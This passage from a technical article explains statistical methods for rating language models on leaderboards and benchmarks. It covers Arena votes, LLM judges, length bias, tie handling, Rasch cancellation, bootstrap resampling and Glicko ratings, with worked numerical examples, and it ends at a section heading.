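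The improvement on unaltered votes was much smaller. am-ELO had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.750 for the ordinary fit, with a margin of about 0.007 on each. AUC measures how well the ratings predict votes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method is therefore most useful against careless or malicious voters who vote often, and it suits a company with a fixed panel of annotators better than a public site where most visitors vote only a few times. It also rates annotators by how much they agree with the others, so an expert who notices errors the others miss could get a low c.

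### Standards that rise over time

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, perhaps because their own standards have risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this explanation in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,795,852 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They selected the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights, and measured how verdicts on the same pair changed from month to month.

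Besides choosing an answer or declaring a tie, Arena voters could say that both answers were bad. The share who did so averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase was similar after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Chen and colleagues also found an increase when they used network addresses to follow the same voters over time.

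Relative preferences were much steadier. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. It had fallen during 2023, when votes were far fewer and covered a small set of early models, so the evidence for stable preferences comes mainly from January to August 2024.

Rising standards can still shrink rating gaps, because many fits count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues do in their ratings. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and ordinary ties stay at 19% of all votes. If the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's score drops from 60.9% to 59.6%, and its lead shrinks from 77 points to 68. A fit to the decisive votes alone would give a lead of 120 points both before and after the rise.

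A leaderboard that compares ratings from different years should therefore keep some unchanged models in the battles throughout. Chen and colleagues also used such models to correct the share of "both are bad" votes. They estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without a correction, a rising share of rejected answers is weak evidence that a model has deteriorated. The average Arena model of August 2024 would have had an expected score of 78% against that of May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period as at the start.

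### Language models as judges

Human votes are expensive, so many developers ask a language model to judge the answers instead. The choice of judge can shift a model's score by more than the reported margin of error. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) describe a Gemini 2.5 model whose win rate on the Arena-Hard leaderboard fell from 79% to 49% when the judge changed, which moved it from 2nd place to 8th.

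Eight judge models scored pairs of answers from Arena from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. The usual approach turns the average difference in scores into a win, a tie or a loss. The resulting ratings put the 55 models in nearly the right order, but differed from the ratings based on human votes by 45.9 points on average. Strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low.

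Hard verdicts treat a narrow preference as if it were a decisive one. Kargi and Salinas replace them with a probability, in a method they call Soft-Elo:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−βs)

where s is the difference in scores and β is a constant fitted to human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a lead of one point becomes a 62% chance and a lead of four points becomes 88%. A hard verdict would count either as a full win. The Bradley-Terry fit then uses these probabilities in place of wins and losses. The average error fell to 17.9 points, and the rank correlation with the human leaderboard changed by no more than 0.012 for any judge.

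The ranking was less stable on ComparIA, a collection of votes on French-language conversations. Soft-Elo reduced the error for all seven judges tested there, but two of them, both Qwen models, ranked the contestants much less accurately than before.

| Judge on ComparIA | Error, hard verdicts (points) | Error, Soft-Elo (points) | Rank correlation, hard verdicts | Rank correlation, Soft-Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
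| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 161.3 | 30.6 | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.9 | 47.8 | 0.845 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.4 | 49.7 | 0.808 | 0.577 |

The size of the Qwen judges' score differences weakly predicted which answer people would prefer. The fitted β was therefore only 0.13 or 0.14, which moved every probability towards 50% and brought the ratings closer together. When ratings are too spread out, narrowing their range can reduce the average error even as the ranking gets worse, so anyone who uses Soft-Elo should check both. Qwen3-32B also changed its preferred answer in 46.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped, a fault that developers can detect without human votes.

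Kargi and Salinas also calculate a margin of error that covers the disagreement between judge and people. They take models that have both kinds of rating and divide each model's error by its bootstrap standard error. With 27 such models, they use the 26th smallest ratio as the multiplier for a 90% interval. If the multiplier is 4 and a new model's standard error is 10 points, the interval is its rating plus or minus 40 points. This method, called a conformal interval, doesn't assume anything about how the errors are distributed, but it does require new models to resemble those used for calibration.

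The typical Soft-Elo interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 points for hard verdicts. Even 74 points is more than twice the 34-point spread among the top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The method can therefore place a new model in roughly the right part of the table, but it can't identify the best of the leaders. The multipliers also transferred poorly to a newer set of Arena votes. Intervals meant to include the human rating 90% of the time did so only 71% of the time until Kargi and Salinas recalculated the multiplier from the new data.

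### Style and length

Human voters and language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. The study rated each type of answer as if it were a separate model.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
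| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which implies they would prefer the long answer about 58% of the time. Experts and GPT-4 penalized major errors heavily, but GPT-4 still preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain. Some of the preference for length may be reasonable, because a 100-word answer can contain more useful detail.

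Wu and Aji propose separate Elo ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Judging these separately made GPT-4 better at penalizing factual errors but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments, since asking people to rate accuracy does not help much if they don't check the facts.

Arena instead adjusts for style within the fit. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always longer. If the fit estimates from votes across the site that this difference in length adds 0.3 logits, or 52 points, the adjusted lead is 18 points. The fit can separate length from strength because the same model writes answers of different lengths. However, the adjustment may also remove credit that a model deserves for including more useful information. The adjusted rating is more informative for a company that plans to limit answer length anyway.

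A developer can also tune a model to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for review and said it would add the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

### Publishing the best of several variants

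Before releasing a model, a company can test several private variants on Arena and then publish the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They argue that this inflates the published ratings. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

Part of the gain from such testing is luck. Even if all the variants are equally strong, their measured ratings will differ, and the highest one will probably be too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. But a company that could publish either score would choose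 1069.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. The paper reports its simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the simulation assumed. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

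A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate of how much luck can raise a rating. A rating based on 3,000 decisive votes against well-measured opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally strong variants would on average be rated 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. If the final rating combines the 3,000 test votes with 3,000 new ones cast after the release, about half of this gain disappears.

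Real differences between variants do not fade in this way. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so Arena's voters may really have preferred one of them. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if Arena's voters resemble the model's eventual users and write similar prompts. If they don't, the company may release the variant Arena's voters prefer even though another would suit its customers better.

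Arena also said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Arena published only the released model's score. Willison objected that this still hides the other scores, which would help people see how well the company builds useful models. In its reply to the paper, Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. This would remove most of the luck from the score, but the other variants' scores would remain unpublished.

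### When a few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings to confirm the change.

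| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Such upsets have the most influence because they are so unlikely under the fitted ratings. But for a model with about 5,000 votes, removing one upset would typically raise its rating by less than 0.2 points. The two GPT-4 models must therefore have been almost exactly tied.

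Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, so their result doesn't show that two random votes are likely to change the leader. Still, first place can carry almost no information when the gap is this small. Arena's intervals give some protection, but Huang and colleagues also found cases where removing a small share of votes made a model lose its sole first place in a ranking based on intervals.

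MT-bench's greater robustness may come from its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so the gap at the top may be larger. Before announcing a winner, an analyst can check on a laptop in a few minutes whether removing a few votes would change the result, and then read those votes.

### Cycles

A single rating per model also can't represent circular preferences. Such cycles can arise even if voters are perfectly consistent on each kind of prompt. Suppose a site has three equally common kinds:

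| Kind of prompt | Voters' order of preference |
|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, C |
| Letters | B, C, A |
| Translation | C, A, B |

A vote-based rating can depend on how often each pair of models meets. If three models are compared equally often on coding, translation and letters, A might win every vote against B on coding and translation, B every vote against C on coding and letters, and C every vote against A on letters and translation, with each losing every vote on the remaining task. Each model then wins two thirds of its votes against one rival and loses two thirds against the other. If all pairs meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the three models the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each model in every match. If the site pairs A with B more often than it pairs the others, A gets the highest rating, even though the models and voters are the same.

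Cycles also affect benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent, because a different opponent can produce a different ranking. Kargi and Salinas use several opponents partly for this reason. This makes the result depend less on any one opponent but does not remove the cycle. To look for cycles, an analyst can compare each pair's observed win rate with the rate the ratings predict. If the two rates differ greatly for pairs with many votes, separate ratings for each kind of prompt will describe the models better than one overall rating.

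## Making matches between models out of right and wrong answers

An analyst with an answer key can create matches between models without voters. When one model gets a question right and the other gets it wrong, the first model wins. If both are right or both are wrong, the question is a tie, which the analyst either drops or counts as half a win for each model before running a Bradley-Terry fit.

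The treatment of ties can change the result several times over. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 150 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

A has an accuracy of 80% and B has 70%. The table supports three different rating gaps:

| Method | A's odds relative to B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 150 to 50, or 3 to 1 | 191 |
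| Compare the odds of a right answer | 800/200 against 700/300, or 1.71 to 1 | 94 |
| Count ties as half-wins | 550 to 450, or 1.22 to 1 | 35 |

Researchers either drop ties or count them as half a win for each model. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested 29 models on multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance and dropped ties because they "carry no signal". *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses half-wins, although its matches come from judged answers rather than an answer key. Half-wins make more sense for judged answers or chess games, where a draw suggests that the players are about equally strong, than for questions with an answer key, where two right answers may only mean that the question was easy.

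### Why difficulty cancels on split questions

Under the Rasch model, A's odds of answering question j correctly are e^(θ_A − β_j) and B's are e^(θ_B − β_j). If the two answers are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed, the chances of the two kinds of split are

P(A right, B wrong) = e^(θ_A − β_j) / [(1 + e^(θ_A − β_j)) × (1 + e^(θ_B − β_j))]

P(B right, A wrong) = e^(θ_B − β_j) / [(1 + e^(θ_A − β_j)) × (1 + e^(θ_B − β_j))]

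The denominators are the same. Dividing the first chance by the second leaves e^(θ_A − θ_B), and the difficulty β_j disappears. The chance that A wins a split question is therefore

P(A right | exactly one is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

which is the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* credits this derivation to David Andrich, who published it in 1978. Dropping the ties therefore estimates the same gap as the difference between two Rasch abilities.

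Suppose A is 191 points stronger than B, so its odds of a right answer are always three times B's.

| Question | B right | A right | Only A right | Only B right | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 96.4% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| Medium | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 30% |

In every row, A wins three split questions for every one that B wins. Difficulty affects only how often the models split, so very easy and very hard questions, which rarely split the models, contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

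Differences in discrimination and the effects of guessing do not cancel when two models answer the same question. If questions differ in discrimination, the odds that model A wins a split question, which only one model answers correctly, become e^(a_j(θ_A − θ_B)), so a more discriminating question gives a larger gap. On a four-option question that neither model can solve, each has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so they split 37.5% of the time and each wins half of the splits. These random wins pull the measured gap towards zero.

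### Why half-wins give the order of accuracy

When ties count as half-wins, A's score against B has a simple form. Let r_A and r_B be the numbers of right answers and N the number of questions. The questions that only A got right, minus those that only B got right, equal r_A − r_B, because the shared successes cancel. A's score is therefore

½ + (r_A − r_B) / 2N

or one half plus half the difference in accuracy. In the example that is 0.5 + 0.10/2 = 0.55. For small differences, each percentage point of accuracy is worth about 3.5 Elo points, however hard the questions were.

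The result extends to any number of models. If M models all answer every question and R is the total number of right answers, adding up model i's scores against the others gives

W_i = (M − 1)N/2 + (M × r_i − R)/2

Only r_i differs between models, so the model with the most right answers also has the most wins. Because every pair plays the same number of matches, a higher rating always means more expected wins, which in a Bradley-Terry fit equal the actual wins. Fitting half-wins to a complete response matrix therefore ranks the models exactly by accuracy, with ratings on a scale like the one used in chess.

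This no longer holds when models have answered different questions. One pair of models may then be compared on easy questions and another pair on hard ones, and counting ties as half-wins will make the gap look smaller for the pair that tied more often. Under the Rasch model, dropping the ties avoids this problem because question difficulty cancels out.

### How one table gives three gaps

The 1,000 questions in the example could consist of three groups. Both models are almost always right on 500 easy questions and almost always wrong on 100 very hard ones. On the other 400, A has a 75% chance of being right and B has a 50% chance. Those 400 should produce about 150 wins for A, 50 wins for B, 150 questions that both get right and 50 that both get wrong. Adding the easy and hard groups to these counts gives the original table.

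The next table shows the gaps after removing the easy and hard groups, and after adding another 1,000 easy questions.

| Test | Accuracy of A and B | Ties dropped | Accuracy log-odds | Ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 medium questions | 75%, 50% | 191 | 191 | 89 |
| Original 1,000 questions | 80%, 70% | 191 | 94 | 35 |
| 2,000 questions, with 1,000 more easy ones | 90%, 85% | 191 | 80 | 17 |

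The models are the same in every row. Dropping ties always gives a gap of 191 points because the added questions produce no splits. The log-odds of the models' accuracies give the same gap as the split questions only when all the questions are equally hard, as in the first row. Mixing in easy and hard questions brings the odds computed from overall accuracy closer together, even though A's odds are still three times B's on each question. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gap further, because every question that both models get right or both get wrong adds a draw.

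If the 100 very hard questions had four options and both models guessed, A would win about 169 splits in total and B about 69. The rating gap would then be 156 points instead of 191.

A larger gap is not necessarily better established. With 200 split questions, the 95% margin is about 56 points for the 191-point gap and about 9 points for the 35-point gap, so both gaps are clearly above zero, by a similar number of standard errors. The 191-point gap means that A wins 75% of the split questions, not of all questions.

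### When dropping ties changes the order

De Silva and colleagues used 5,180 questions to rate models. With 406 pairs of models, that makes about 2.1 million possible matches, of which 633,252 had a winner. The fit therefore left out the other 70%, including every match on the 178 questions that all models got right and the 144 that none did.

De Silva and colleagues argue that these ratings handle differences in difficulty automatically, whereas accuracy gives every question the same weight. That is true of questions that all the models get right or all get wrong, but the ratings give no general bonus for solving hard ones. Suppose k of the other 28 models answer a question correctly. A model that is also right gains 28 − k wins, which is many if the question is hard, and a model that is wrong takes k losses, which is many if the question is easy. The difference between being right and wrong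 is therefore 28, whatever the difficulty.

Wins minus losses therefore rank the models exactly as accuracy does when the matrix is complete. The fitted ratings can still give a different order, because some pairs have far more split questions than others. In this constructed example, B and C might be two versions of the same model, which are usually right or wrong together:

| Pair | Wins on split questions |
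|---|---|
| A against B | 40 to 38 |
| A against C | 42 to 31 |
| B against C | 10 to 1 |

A answered two more questions correctly than B, but the fit puts B about 18 points above A, because B's 10-to-1 record against C implies a very large lead over a model that A beat only narrowly. Truong and Koyejo prove that, under the Rasch model, the total number of right answers contains all the information about a model's ability, so a full Rasch fit to the same complete matrix would put A first. The two methods estimate the same gaps if the Rasch model is correct, but they can disagree on a finite set of questions. In DiagnosticIQ, the ratings ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did.

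### The same method in educational testing

Educational researchers have long used this cancellation to compare questions instead of people. For each pair of questions, they take the people who got exactly one right, and the people's abilities cancel. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, trace the approach to work from 1982 and 1995. The 1995 version adds up the log-likelihoods of all pairs of answers by the same person. Replacing questions with models and people with questions turns it into the Bradley-Terry fit to split questions.

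This is called conditional estimation, because it uses only the cases where exactly one answer is right. The alternative is to estimate all abilities and difficulties together by maximum likelihood. Yang and Ma note that if the number of questions stays fixed, this joint method does not converge to the true question difficulties, however many people take the test. Similarly, if the set of models stays fixed, it does not converge to their true abilities, however many questions they answer. With only two models, the joint method puts the difficulty of each split question exactly halfway between the two abilities and doubles the gap between them, so in the example it would give 382 points instead of 191. The bias shrinks as the number of models grows.

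The pairwise method has its own weakness, which is that the matches overlap. If A alone is right on a question, its one answer produces a win against every other model. Yang and Ma solve this by using each answer at most once. Applied to language models, their procedure would work as follows:

1. For each question, shuffle the models that answered it and divide them into separate pairs.
2. Keep the pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong.
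3. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the matches that remain.
4. Repeat with new random pairs and average the ratings.

With 29 models, each question gives at most 14 matches instead of 406. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) points out that the numbers of matches per pair still depend on one another, but the results are independent once the pairings are fixed. A single shuffle discards some information, but Yang and Ma show that this raises the estimation error by at most a modest factor, and that averaging over several shuffles reduces the loss in practice.

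### When some tasks supply most of the matches

Benchmarks often combine tasks of very different sizes. Suppose A beats B by 30 to 10 on split coding questions but loses by 150 to 250 on split trivia questions. Pooling all 440 matches puts B ahead by 64 Elo points, mostly because the benchmark has more trivia. If both tasks have equal weight, A's average share of wins is (75% + 37.5%)/2, or 56%, and A leads by 44 points.

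Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, use this kind of weighting for Game Arena, where language models play ten different games. Their data include 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess games. Each match in game g has the weight

w_g = 1 / N_g

where N_g is the number of matches in that game. Every game then has a total weight of one, and a single chess game counts about 3.4 times as much as a single poker match. The fit multiplies each match's log-likelihood by its weight. For test questions, N_g would be the number of split matches in a task, or the number of all matches if ties count as half-wins.

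Compared with an unweighted fit, the weights changed the order of 20 of the 741 pairs of models and moved no model more than five places. The top five models were the same. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't account for whether two games test nearly the same skill or whether a game separates the models well. A benchmark with three similar algebra tasks and one coding task would still give algebra three quarters of the total weight.

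Equal weighting also makes the rating depend heavily on small tasks. In the coding and trivia example, the margin of error is about 33 points for the pooled gap and about 50 for the balanced gap, so A's 44-point lead could be due to chance. Collecting more coding questions would be better than relying on the 40 split ones.

DiagnosticIQ has the same imbalance, since 58% of its questions are about air handling units. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks second and GPT-5.4 third in its pooled ratings, as they do by plain accuracy. When De Silva and colleagues instead averaged accuracy across the 16 equipment types, GPT-5.4 came second with 72.1% and Gemini third with 70.8%.

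### Resampling questions, not matches

When matches come from test questions, each repetition of the bootstrap should draw whole questions, with all their matches, instead of individual matches.

Resampling individual matches would treat one answer as many pieces of evidence. In DiagnosticIQ, the average question produced 122 matches from 29 answers. If M models are equally strong and answer independently once difficulty is fixed, intervals from resampled matches are too narrow by a factor of √(M/2). This factor is 3.8 for 29 models and 7.1 for 100. It is 1 for two models, because each question then supplies at most one match.

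Plomecka and colleagues measured a milder form of this error. In two of their ten games, each side consists of two copies of the same model, and the program that schedules matches counted each match in those games as four results. Using all four results in the bootstrap narrowed the average interval from 13.8 points to 12.7. Their published intervals count each match once.

The analyst can resample correctly only if each match is stored with a question identifier. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry ratings to a table of winners and losers that lacks the identifiers needed to group matches by prompt, so its bootstrap had to resample individual rows.

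Even questions may be too small a unit. De Silva and colleagues did resample questions, 500 times, and reported these ratings for the top three models:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1727 | 1711 to 1742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1698 | 1684 to 1714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1692 | 1678 to 1708 |

The paper's appendix describes Claude's interval as separate from the other two, although it overlaps Gemini's by three points. The larger problem is that the 5,180 questions come from only 118 maintenance rules written by experts, or about 44 questions per rule. A model that recognizes a rule tends to answer many of its questions correctly. A test comparing the top two models gave a p-value of 0.15 when questions were treated as independent and 0.51 when each rule counted as one observation.

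The paper estimates that the 5,180 questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Its accuracy intervals became 3.2 times wider when calculated by rule, which suggests a figure of roughly 500 instead. If the rating intervals widened by the same factor, their margins would grow from about 15 points to about 50, and Claude's 29-point lead over Gemini would be well within the uncertainty. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole groups of related questions when questions are generated from shared templates, passages or rules.

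## Treating each question as an opponent

An analyst can also rate models by matching them against the questions. Unlike matches between models, these matches use each answer only once and give every question a difficulty rating on the same scale as the models' ratings.

### The procedure

1. Give every model and every question the same starting rating, such as 1500.
2. List all the answers in the response matrix and shuffle them.
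3. For each answer, compute the model's expected score from the two current ratings.
4. Move the two ratings by the same amount in opposite directions.

The formulas are the same as for two models, where E is the model's expected score and S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R_model ← R_model + K × (S − E)

R_question ← R_question − K × (S − E)

For a model rated 1500 and K = 32, they give these changes:

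| Question's rating | Expected score | Model's change if right | Model's change if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 76% | +7.7 | −24.3 |
| 1500 | 50% | +16.0 | −16.0 |
| 1700 | 24% | +24.3 | −7.7 |

If the model solves the 1700 question, it rises to 1524.3 and the question falls to 1675.7.

Papers on educational software usually give K in logits. Pelanek reports that earlier studies of students used K = 0.4, which is about 69 Elo points, a very large K by chess standards.

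On multiple-choice questions, a model can answer correctly by guessing. Pelanek's correction for a question with k options replaces the expected score E with 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × E. With four options, the 1500-rated model's expected score on the 1700-rated question rises from 24% to 43%. The model then gains 18.2 points for a right answer instead of 24.3, and loses 13.8 for a wrong one instead of 7.7. Without the correction, a four-option question that every model can only guess at will look only 191 points harder than each model's own level, because a 25% success rate means odds of 3 to 1 against.

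Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, matched 20 language models against the 13,957 test questions of MMLU, for a total of 279,140 matches. They also rated vision and driving systems, whose results are often only partly right, so S can be any score between 0 and 1.

### An uncertainty for each rating

Sequential Elo moves a question in its first match as far as a model that has already played thousands. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls it Elo's fundamental weakness that it treats all ratings as equally precise. His earlier Glicko system, which Sun and colleagues use, gives each rating R an uncertainty σ, the standard deviation of a bell curve around it. When player i meets player j, where either can be a model or a question, the formulas are

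q = ln 10 / 400 ≈ 0.00576

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²σ_j²/π²)

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(R_i − R_j)/400))

1/σ_new² = 1/σ_i² + q² g² E(1 − E)

R_new = R_i + q × σ_new² × g × (S − E)

The factor g is close to 1 when the opponent's rating is precise. It is smaller when the rating is uncertain, so the result counts for less. The fourth line adds the information from the match to what was already known about player i. If a player has several matches at once, the analyst adds up the terms from all of them in the last two lines.

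Suppose a model answers a question correctly and both have a rating of 1500. Sun and colleagues start every player with σ = 350.

| Match | Model's rating | Model's σ | Question's rating | Question's σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, new question | 1500 to 1662 | 350 to 290 | 1500 to 1338 | 350 to 290 |
| Established model, new question | 1500 to 1502 | 30 to 30 | 1500 to 1325 | 350 to 247 |

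In the second row, the question loses 175 points while the model gains fewer than two. In Glicko, q × σ² corresponds to K in sequential Elo. It equals 32 when σ is 75 points and 0.09 when σ is 4, so Glicko works like sequential Elo with a separate, shrinking K for each model and question.

Anyone implementing this method will need the formulas given here or in Glickman, because the AGI-Elo paper omits the factor q² from the sum that updates σ. The printed formula would move two new players by only 0.02 points in their first match and cut σ from 350 to 3. The paper's ratings run as high as 2446, so they can't have come from that formula.

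The original Glicko also increases σ over time, since a player's ability may have changed since the last tournament. According to *glicko boost*, it replaces σ with √(σ² + c²), up to a maximum of 350. Sun and colleagues leave this step out, which is reasonable for models with fixed weights. Their σ is still only a rough guide to the error in a rating, because Glicko's measure of uncertainty rests on approximations, as *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* points out.

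### Why question ratings are coarse

In the MMLU run, each model played 13,957 matches and each question only 20. If the opponents' ratings are known, the standard error of a fitted rating is about

174 / √(sum of E(1 − E) over its matches)

points. Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance in a typical match, so that E(1 − E) is 0.16. A model's standard error is then about 4 points, and a question's is about 97. The 95% margin for a single question is therefore about ±190 points, which is too wide to say which of two questions is harder unless they are far apart. Averages over many questions are more useful. The mean rating of 100 questions on one topic would have a standard error of about 10 points if their errors were independent.

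A question that no model solves has no finite fitted rating, for the same reason that a model with only wins has none. Sequential Elo still gives it a rating, but that rating depends on the settings. A question that starts at 1500 and beats 20 models rated 1500 finishes at 1718 with K = 32 and at 1538 with K = 4.

Sun and colleagues propose measuring how far a model is from mastering a task by the gap between its rating and that of the hardest question in the dataset. On MMLU, the hardest question was rated 287 points above the best model. The highest of 13,957 coarse ratings is likely to be too high by chance, and if no model solved the question, its rating mostly reflects the starting values and the size of the steps. The question may also have a wrong answer key. It would be safer to measure the distance to a rating that, say, 95% of questions fall below.

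Learning software usually has the opposite imbalance. Pelanek expects many students to answer each question and each student to answer relatively few. One exception is the French medical training site studied in *Adaptation of the Multi-Concept Multivariate Elo Rating System* (Kandemir, Vie and colleagues, 2024). Over six months, 8,616 students gave 26.8 million answers to 357,317 questions, or about 3,100 answers per student and 75 per question. That is still several times as many answers per question as in the MMLU run.

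### Choosing K and the number of passes

Because of this imbalance, one K rarely suits both models and questions. A question that meets 20 evenly matched models keeps about 89% of its starting rating error with K = 4, and 39% with K = 32. But K = 32 is far too large for the models. Even with exact question ratings, a model's rating fluctuates around its best value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many questions it answers. A joint fit to about 40 well-chosen questions would be equally precise.

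A common solution is to let K shrink separately for each player:

K(n) = a / (1 + b × n)

where n is the number of matches that the player has already had. Pelanek gives a = 1 logit and b = 0.05 as values that researchers fitted to student data. In Elo points, this K starts at 174 and falls to 87 after 20 matches, 29 after 100 and 3.4 after 1,000. The exact values may not matter much. Abdi, Khosravi and colleagues (2019), in *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems*, searched for the best a and b on algebra exercises and found that the results were not very sensitive to them. When the two sides have different K values, a match no longer leaves the sum of all ratings unchanged, so the analyst should fix the scale afterwards, for example by setting the mean question rating to 1500.

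Kandemir and colleagues warn that a poor starting rating can distort later updates for a long time, and that a rating typically needs at least 100 answers to become reliable. Starting the medical students' ratings from the previous year's data reduced the errors considerably. An analyst with a complete response matrix can similarly base each question's starting rating on the share of models that solved it. A question that 5 of 20 models solved would start 191 points above the average model.

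The analyst can also make more than one pass through the matrix, which Pelanek notes is usual in stochastic gradient descent. Extra passes remove the influence of the starting values. If K also shrinks towards zero, the ratings converge to the joint maximum-likelihood fit. As noted earlier, that fit doubles the gap between ratings when there are only two models. With 20 models, it overstates gaps by roughly 5%, which doesn't change the ranking.

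It is best to remove questions that every model solved or every model missed before making repeated passes, because their ratings will become more extreme with each pass. Glicko should make only one pass, because it treats each match as new evidence. A second pass over the same answers would shrink σ by a factor of about 1.4 without adding information.

### Does solving hard questions earn a higher rating?

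The rating changes in the table appear to reward models for solving hard questions, since a right answer to the 1700 question earns three times as many points as one to the 1300 question. Sun and colleagues present the heavier penalty for failing an easy question as an advantage of their system. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark that fits a Rasch model to language models' attempts at math problems, describes a right answer to a hard problem as more informative about ability than one to an easy problem.

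A right answer earns more points on a hard question than on an easy one, but a wrong answer also loses fewer. With K = 32, a model rated 1500 gains 24.3 points for a right answer on a question rated 1700 and loses 7.7 for a wrong one. On a question rated 1300, it gains 7.7 or loses 24.3. The difference between right and wrong is 32 points on both questions, because the update subtracts K × E points whatever the answer, where E is the model's expected score, and adds K points if the answer is right. Two models with the same rating have the same total subtracted for the same questions, so only the number of right answers separates them.

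The evidence balances in the same way. Suppose we want to know whether a model's true rating is 1500 or 1700:

| Answer | Chance if rated 1500 | Chance if rated 1700 | What the answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a 1900 question | 9% | 24% | 1700, by 2.6 to 1 |
| Wrong on a 1900 question | 91% | 76% | 1500, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Right on a 1300 question | 76% | 91% | 1700, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Wrong on a 1300 question | 24% | 9% | 1500, by 2.6 to 1 |

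Solving the hard question is strong evidence for the higher rating, but missing the easy one is equally strong evidence against it. Solving only the hard question is therefore the same evidence about a model's ability as solving only the easy one, and here that evidence favours neither rating.

### Why only the number of right answers matters

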